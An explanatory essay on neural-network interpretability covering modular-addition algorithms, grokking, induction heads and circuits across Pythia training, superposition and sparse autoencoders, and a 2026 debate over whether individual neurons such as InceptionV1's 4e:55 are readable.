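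The pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs whose sum is 3 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only needs to determine which line the midpoint is on. The method gets its name from picturing each line as a pair of opposite pizza slices.

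The clock method has to multiply cosines and sines, but the pizza method can manage with absolute values, which pairs of ReLUs can supply. If the midpoint has coordinates (p, q), the network can approximate the position of the answer on the circle by

first coordinate = |p| − |q|

second coordinate = (|p + q| − |p − q|) / √2

For 7 and 8, p and q are both −0.68. The formulas give 0 and 0.97. This is very close to the clock method's (0, 1) and also points to 3.

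The methods differ when the inputs are far apart. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre. The sums are 8 and 10, but a pizza network with one circle cannot distinguish them. In general, if w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the scores for a candidate c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

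The extra factor in the pizza score is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to identify the method. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network answered 33% of the problems correctly with one circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles.

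Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two designs. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza method and those with strong attention the clock method, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks' methods for later study.

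### One account of both methods

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, to find 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide the sum by 3, which leaves remainder 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. Dividing it by 4 leaves remainder 3, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11, and only 3 is on both lists.

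A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency instead picks out a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and that the right answer is where the groups overlap. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies also grew this way in their experiments with clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

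Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction more directly. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues released and plotted the signals entering its hidden units. Under the clock method, the points should form a ring, but they filled a disc, as they do in a pizza network. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

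If the later work is right, part of the 2023 explanation needs correcting. Nanda and colleagues thought that attention multiplied the waves before they reached the hidden units, but the later work finds that the first hidden layer receives little more than the sum of a wave for one input and a wave for the other. The earlier ablations don't settle this, because they tested the frequencies and the signals passed to the final weights, and both are much the same in the two methods.

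Zhong and colleagues did find that their pizza network's final scores depended far more on the distance between the inputs than their clock network's did. Both groups may be right, since networks can start from similar signals and then process them differently. If so, the number of methods depends partly on how detailed the descriptions are. The remainder account covers more networks than the clock or pizza account does, but it gives less detail about how any one network computes its answer.

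### Predicting the switch

Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would switch, and several papers from 2026 address this problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides training into memorisation and two later stages. In the first later stage, the network keeps reducing its training loss while weight decay removes extra frequencies, and the loss on unseen problems drops sharply. In the second, weight decay alone slowly brings accuracy close to perfect. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), Boursier and colleagues have proved that a delay between memorising and generalising can occur, because once a network fits its data, weight decay becomes the main source of change, and it acts more slowly than the original fitting.

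*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that networks learning addition with modulus 97 grok only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that too much or too little prevents generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes of 7,560 runs with modulus 23. In its examples, which also differ in step size, a network with a weight decay of 0.00003 only memorised its training problems, while one with 0.00012 reached 90% accuracy on unseen problems after 8,300 steps. A third, with 0.00125, learned to solve its training problems but later lost that ability.

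Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula for the time of the switch to results from 384 combinations of settings:

time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × step size^−0.50 × weight decay^−0.64

Doubling the training data makes the switch come about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width makes it come only 1.2 times sooner. The formula summarises experiments and isn't derived from a theory. It explains 73% of the variation and has no term for the random seed. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their seeds, and all five finished memorising at around step 1,400 but completed the later phases at different times.

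## Language models followed through training

Researchers could recognise the new method that a network switched to for modular addition because they knew the mathematics. No comparable formula describes English, so studies of language models usually pick one narrow ability, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and check how the model does it at different points in training.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and its loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high probability. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text (pre-training), then often adapt it with a smaller amount of specialized material (fine-tuning). Each attention layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head computes how much signal to take from each earlier token and passes on the combined signal.

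### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later breaks off after another "Mrs". Two attention heads can together predict "Dursley". A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, takes information from tokens with that mark and raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the phrase need not have occurred in the training data. Induction heads can also continue longer phrases, such as "sat on the mat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

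Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to see when induction heads appear. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of this loss. In models with more than one layer, it rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed, and then stayed there. At that level, the model gives the right token, on average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

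After the change, the models made better predictions but also new mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. This mistake is good evidence that the models had learned a new rule, because an improvement in their old method would not explain it.

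In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, developed it only after Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could use the previous token. For large models, the evidence was only a correlation, sometimes based on 15 checkpoints. The researchers also warned that the mechanism could change later even if the score stayed constant.

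Later work justified the warning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models and tested whether the models could still pick up a task from a few examples. This ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose signals encode the task the examples illustrate, and many of these had been induction heads earlier in training. The two studies measured different things, since picking up a task from examples is only one use of earlier text. Still, a head's function after 5 billion tokens of training may differ from its function in the finished model.

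### The same method in different heads

Much of this research uses Pythia, a suite of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched the checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights for the circuits behind four simple tasks.

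One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The fully trained models do this in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on a signal that steers attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name. Another group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

In the model with 160 million weights, one attention head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that function at 30 billion. The main head for continuing series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in another layer got better at it. The model's scores on the tasks hardly changed.

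To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how much of the models' performance on the "John and Mary" task depended on each step. Generally, more than 50% of performance depended on each step, and more than 70% on the final one. None of these shares shifted dramatically when heads changed function.

The claim that "the learned rules change during training" can therefore refer to changes in the weights, the components or the rule itself. Weights change at every step, and components change when a head gains or loses a function. The rule changes only when the model starts to reach its answers by a different procedure, as the modular addition network did. In the "John and Mary" task, the weights and components changed but the rule did not. This is the best evidence so far that an explanation of a finished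 model can also hold for much of its earlier training.

Tigges and colleagues traced the method for only one task, in one family of models, and only after all its parts were in place. They expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. The three-step description is also coarse enough that it can still fit after a model changes a good deal. For instance, the smallest model that learned the task lacked one type of head that the larger ones used, yet it counts as following the same method.

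Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look more sudden than it was. After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only one falls in the window in which Olsson's models formed induction heads. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that in-context learning develops gradually on complex tasks but seems to appear abruptly on easy ones, and suggests that wide checkpoint spacing may explain the abruptness.

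### Ten seeds for each model

A single training run cannot show which changes are typical. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues therefore retrained five of the smaller Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million weights, from nine new random seeds each. The seeds changed the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches. Including the five original runs, this gave 50 runs. The 45 new ones have about 7,000 checkpoints.

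The runs developed on much the same schedule. At every model size, scores began to rise around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to when induction heads form. The amount of information about grammar and meaning in the models' internal signals mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, this corresponds to the same answer on about 62% of the questions. As with the 50 image classifiers in the underspecification study, runs with similar scores disagreed about particular cases.

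Two of the ten training runs with 410 million weights went wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss and poor final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint in a few statistics, such as their average size and spread, and used these to sort the checkpoints into five states. Long before their scores dropped, the two bad runs entered one state too early, and they never reached the next. This is a partial success at reading weights, because it identifies an unhealthy run but doesn't explain what the model has learned. Reliable predictions of final performance also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run at that point would save little training.

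### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose a rule after learning it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

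Both methods give the right answer in training, but two tests tell them apart. In the first, the researchers randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 for each sequence, so only copying could beat 50%. In the second, none of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so only stored labels could help.

Copying appeared first, then slowly faded as the network came to rely on stored labels, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for 50 million steps. An earlier study had stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak, so it could not have shown copying fade under these conditions.

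They call this the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a general method to a narrower one. A penalty on squared weights again favoured the general method and stopped the fading for as long as they trained, but the fading returned when the penalty was too strong. They suspect that attention never matches two images perfectly, so using stored labels would give a slightly lower loss in the long run. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), supports this. When the example in the sequence matched the final image, stored labels lost their long-run advantage and the network kept copying.

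None of these networks was a language model, and the main experiments used only two seeds. Text has many different words, most of them rare, and Singh and colleagues found that both properties delay the fading. Their result is a warning for developers who train small models for a very long time, because a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model still uses its earlier method.

### Tracking features and control of the answer

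To follow features that nobody has named in advance, researchers can train a second network, called a crosscoder, on the internal signals of several checkpoints at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how a crosscoder translates these signals into one shared list of features but uses separate weights to reconstruct each checkpoint's signals. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, training pushes that checkpoint's weights for the feature towards zero, so comparing the weights shows at which checkpoint a feature appears or vanishes.

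*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this method to Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One feature responded to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". The first checkpoint accounted for 53% of the feature's total measured influence across the three, the second for 33% and the last for 15%, so the model relied on it less as training went on. This account of training is incomplete because some features had no clear interpretation, and the crosscoder left more of its features unused when the checkpoints were far apart.

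*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tracked a rule for combining word endings as language models trained. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

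To find out what determined the answer, the researchers blocked attention from the answer to one part of the prompt and measured how the preference between the two words shifted. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, blocking the misleading "-um" in the example had the larger effect. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, blocking the word "many" in the question came to have the larger effect. Yet the model didn't choose the right word more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't write the word without being offered candidates until about 3.6 trillion.

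For about 900 billion tokens, an accuracy test would have shown no progress on this task, although a different part of the prompt already controlled the answer. The modular addition network had a similar hidden period. The switch in OLMo-2-7B came after at least 60 times as much text as induction heads needed in Olsson's models, so such changes can also happen later in training.

The order was common, but not every model followed it. Yang and colleagues examined sixteen other series of checkpoints. Four ended above the researchers' accuracy threshold, one was a partial success and eleven failed. Two of the four met every criterion for the same order. One older OLMo model switched back and forth repeatedly. The researchers also could not attribute the change to a few parts, since silencing the five most influential heads reproduced only some of the effect of blocking the prompt.

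### Changing the rule by further training

Yang and colleagues then tried to produce the switch. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on artificial documents that define endings and then prompt for them. The model came to rank the combined word above the alternatives and could write it unaided. Training on a billion extra tokens of ordinary text that defines a term and later uses it had no such effect.

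In a smaller version of the model, researchers penalised ten heads that favoured copying until those heads paid almost no attention to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the right word, so disabling the parts that carried out the old rule had not given it a new one.

Fine-tuning gave similarly narrow results. Exercises built from real documents taught SmolLM2-1.7B to follow new meanings for labels, such as two swapped category names, and it also did this on three data sets it had not trained on. But its answers about word endings did not change. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the word-ending task, accuracy rose at the same time as the switch or before it. The long delay in OLMo-2-7B therefore came from how it was trained, and no one could infer the delay from the finished rule alone.

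### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training is hard to understand for the same reasons as ecosystems and the weather. Their term "learning opacity" covers any failure to understand how the weights develop and what phenomena result, including grokking. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns how particular data produced particular weights. They trace it to three properties:

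| Property | Evidence or reasoning | Consequence for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initialization | Different ways of drawing the starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%, and in another study decided whether a network learned at all | They can rarely foresee the effect of a choice, so they often guess |
| Feedback | Each weight's change depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights | They lack a workable theory of individual weights and rely on experiments and statistics |
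| Sensitivity to data | An invisible change to one training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images | They can't foresee the effect of the data, and an explanation may not hold for other data |

The drug network showed feedback on a small scale. A weight that was already correct changed because another weight was wrong. Its new value affected the next prediction, which affected how every weight changed next.

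Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are fundamental to learning, so damping or removing them would fundamentally change how networks learn. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

### How much of the opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl's evidence on initialization doesn't show sensitivity in the usual sense, where nearly identical starting points lead to very different results. They illustrate the idea with a formula for population growth, x → 4x(1 − x), in which starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.53 and 0.996 after ten steps. The network studies they cite compare strategies for drawing the starting weights, and these strategies differ in the range or spread of all the weights at once. Stein and Raidl consider this a small change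 because only one parameter of the distribution differs. But if a network fails because all its weights started on the wrong scale, that shows only that scale matters.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment that changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. The trained network still differed substantially from one trained without the change.

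Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when such changes matter in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight reliably led the copies to solutions separated by a loss barrier, so a network with the average of their weights performed worse than either copy. The same alteration made later did not have this effect.

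These results support the claim about sensitivity better than the evidence Stein and Raidl use, but they weaken the conclusion. The differences did not grow exponentially, as they do in many chaotic systems. Wider or shallower networks were more stable, as were those whose step size increased more gradually at the start. Kwok and colleagues could not eliminate the instability near the beginning of training, but they reduced it by adjusting ordinary settings, without replacing gradient descent. Pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones, although extra pre-training sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

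Feedback alone does not make a model opaque, and Søgaard's method of adding one property to a transparent model would show this, just as it did for nonlinearity. If the hospital fitted its linear regression by gradient descent, each coefficient's change would depend on the residual, which depends on all the coefficients. Yet a statistician could calculate their final values without running any steps. The difficulty comes from combining feedback with large numbers of nonlinear units.

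Stein and Raidl accept that researchers have full access to the training process, which makes training less like the weather than their comparison suggests. Meteorologists never know the exact state of the atmosphere and cannot run the same day twice, but a developer can record every weight, restore a checkpoint, change one thing and repeat the run, as Kwok and colleagues did. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a record of all 143,000 steps would hold about 59 trillion numbers, compared with 63 billion in the 154 saved checkpoints. The full record would let researchers test explanations by experiment, though it would not explain the run by itself.

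Researchers can already explain some regularities without tracing individual weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified two-layer transformer on a very simple task. They proved that its weights, however many there are, can move in only 19 independent directions during training, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the input length. This model is far simpler than one trained on the internet, but the result shows that sensitivity and feedback don't rule out a theory of when a rule appears.

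Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing training with a few summary quantities instead of every weight. Their claim about irreducible opacity is most plausible for the details that such a summary leaves out. For example, van der Wal and colleagues could describe how the weights went wrong in the two failed Pythia runs, but not why those two seeds failed when the other eight did not.

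## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, names the main object in a photograph. Researchers call one of its hidden neurons 4e:55, after its layer and its place in that layer. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It became the best-known polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, published a different account of it, and researchers have since argued over whether they can read a network's neurons directly.

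According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists discussed polysemantic neurons in the brain in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was discussing possible causes of polysemanticity in artificial networks by the early 1980s.

### What a double meaning does to the weights

*Zoom In* proposed finding the algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. This works if the neurons at both ends of a connection have clear meanings. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means the network uses wheels as evidence of a car.

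A polysemantic neuron makes the weight ambiguous. In an invented example, neuron n outputs cat + car, where each term is 1 if the photograph shows that thing and 0 if it doesn't. The weight from n to the network's score for "car" is 1, which suggests that cats count as evidence of cars. But another neuron, m, responds only to cats and has a weight of −1 to the same score:

car score = n − m = (cat + car) − cat = car

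The responses to cats cancel out, much as the two paths from the irrelevant input did in the network that misled Garson's algorithm. A reader can see this only after finding m. If m also responds to something else, another neuron has to cancel that response, and so on, until the reader needs to understand many neurons to interpret one weight.

Language models seemed to have the same problem. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

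### Five features in two numbers

The leading explanation was superposition. There are far more things worth detecting than a network has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given input. Few photographs show both a cat's face and the front of a car, so one neuron could respond to both and the network would rarely confuse them.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that squeeze a list of features x into fewer hidden values h and then try to recover the list:

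h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same weights to store and recover the features. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features counting more.

With five features and two hidden values, each column of W has two numbers, so we can draw it as an arrow on a flat surface. Five arrows can't all be at right angles to each other, but they can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If each arrow has length 1, the overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs.

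Suppose that only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A negative bias can remove the two readings of 0.31, but it also lowers the correct one, so the arrows need to be slightly longer. Arrows about 1.2 long multiply every reading by 1.45. With a bias of −0.45, the output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 for feature 1 and 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0 for its neighbours. Two numbers can therefore carry five features, as long as only one is on at a time. When two are on, the network makes mistakes:

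| Features that are on | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Output for 3 | Output for 4 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither true feature appears in the network's output, and feature 2, which lies between them, appears instead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar confusion, in which a network that detects "dog" and "heart" together might mistake the combination for "apple".

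The pentagon is worth these mistakes if the features are sparse, meaning rarely on. The alternative is to give two features a hidden value each and always guess the average for the other three. If each feature is on in 1% of cases, independently of the rest, the average squared error is about 0.001 for the pentagon and 0.03 for the alternative. If each is on half the time, several are usually on together, and the pentagon's error rises to 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the alternative.

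The trained networks followed this pattern. When all the features were on most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was off 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon.

Each hidden value in the pentagon responds to several features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, two neurons that output a + b and a − b both respond to both features, although there are only two features and two neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues as writing that their best validation was whether the toy models' predictions matched observations of polysemantic neurons. If neurons like 4e:55 have another explanation, those observations are weaker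 evidence that real networks use superposition in this way.

### A second network to untangle the first

If a network does store features in superposition, researchers have to separate them before they can read anything. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the activity h of the original network's units and describes it with a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero at any moment. In its basic form:

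f = ReLU(E·h + c)

h′ = D·f + d

loss = squared difference between h and h′ + λ × (sum of all the features in f)

E and D are tables of weights, c and d are biases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. With arrows of length 1, the point where feature 1 alone is on could also come from features 2 and 5 together, each at 1.62. Both descriptions reproduce the activity exactly. But the features add up to 1 in one description and 3.24 in the other, so the penalty favours the correct answer. Researchers can then name each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it. (The crosscoder that tracked features across Pythia checkpoints is a variant of this method.)

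Researchers choose how many features the autoencoder can use and how strong the penalty is, and the original network's weights don't specify either number. The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% were shared between seeds. They found the same problem in two other models, though some types of autoencoder were more stable than others. They concluded that the features are a useful way to break up the activity, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses. So even when the network's weights are fixed, they don't identify a unique set of features.

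Sparse autoencoders also find readable features in untrained transformers. When researchers trained autoencoders on the activity of Pythia models with random weights, the features in many settings scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A similar check exposed flaws in some saliency maps. The high scores may arise because text already contains many rare features, such as particular words, which random layers largely preserve. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score doesn't distinguish them from features that were already in the text.

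### A V shape

Researchers would not need the second network if the neurons were readable to begin with. In his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that most of them are. He now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells Ember, a platform for inspecting and adjusting AI models. Goodfire's investors include the AI company Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

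Cammarata looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 and concluded that they share a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

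The strongest evidence for this reading is that it also works for other objects. A V-shape detector would be expected to respond to a pool table, while a detector of cats and cars would not. The dobermann is also informative, because a neuron that simply detected animal faces should respond to it. Cat legs fit the new label less obviously. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The original observation was therefore correct, but the explanation of why one neuron responds to both has changed.

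Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature by combining the outputs of those dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second such circuit.

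He has another explanation, recursive generalization, for most neurons that still seem to have several jobs. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing starts to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think that the neuron mixed unrelated inputs. Knowing how a neuron developed during training can therefore make it easier to understand.

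The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind. He attributes the confusing neurons in the original's last layer to its architecture. With improvements that others had designed to help deep networks learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the training data and model size were the same.

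A patient reader can also find a label that fits almost any short list of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay by Dean Ball, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing-bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, then reveals that Italy makes all of them. The label "made in Italy" is useful only if it predicts new cases, for example that an Italian coffee machine activates the neuron and a German one doesn't.

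Cammarata reports a real neuron in a language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses gave words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This is better evidence than the Italian example, because a fixed procedure produced the link and Cammarata didn't have to invent it.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, he started a project that used one language model to label the neurons of another. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity, wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it, and then predicted the neuron's activity from the description alone. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, counted as interpretable. Cammarata recalls that researchers at Anthropic did no better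 that year. In their small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

The new figures are far higher, but they measure something else:

| | 2023 | 2026, older model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Unit | neurons | neurons, in a random sample of 500 | neuron poles |
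| Standard | a description predicts the neuron's activity | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The two results for GPT-2 XL allow the fairest comparison because the network's weights haven't changed since 2019. The whole rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore comes from better tools, a different standard, or both. Random sampling could shift the 70% by only about four percentage points. The essay's claim that poor tools caused much of the apparent confusion is plausible, but we can't determine from these results how much of the rise comes from better tools.

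The neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, so their activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two ends, or poles, separately. A neuron that detects football at one end and tax law at the other counts as two clean poles, meaning that each has one main job, although anyone who reads its weights has to account for both. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81% of neurons. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

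A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these neurons have one job also depends on how much weak activity researchers include and how broadly they define "one job". Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote and advises readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide. He calls the whole audit preliminary.

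Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions on his blog thezvi, also points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like, but he still thinks the essay contains an important result. Some of the people he quotes were much more excited, including Ball, who works at OpenAI and wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers were generally calmer, and one observer summed up their view as "it's... fine".

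### Firmer tests

Goodfire published the technical companion to the essay on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model of the mixture-of-experts type, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. (Curt Tigges also led the study that followed name-mover heads through Pythia's training.)

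For each token, the researchers first silenced all but the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that a reader can ignore most weak activity, which supports judging neurons by their strong responses. However, a small average rise in loss could hide serious damage to a rare ability.

They then grouped each neuron's strong responses into "modes" by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. This is stricter than comparing the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts can look unrelated and still have the same effect inside the network. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron that responded mainly to Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

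Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in several ways:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activity with predictions based on the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
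- The descriptions helped them write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

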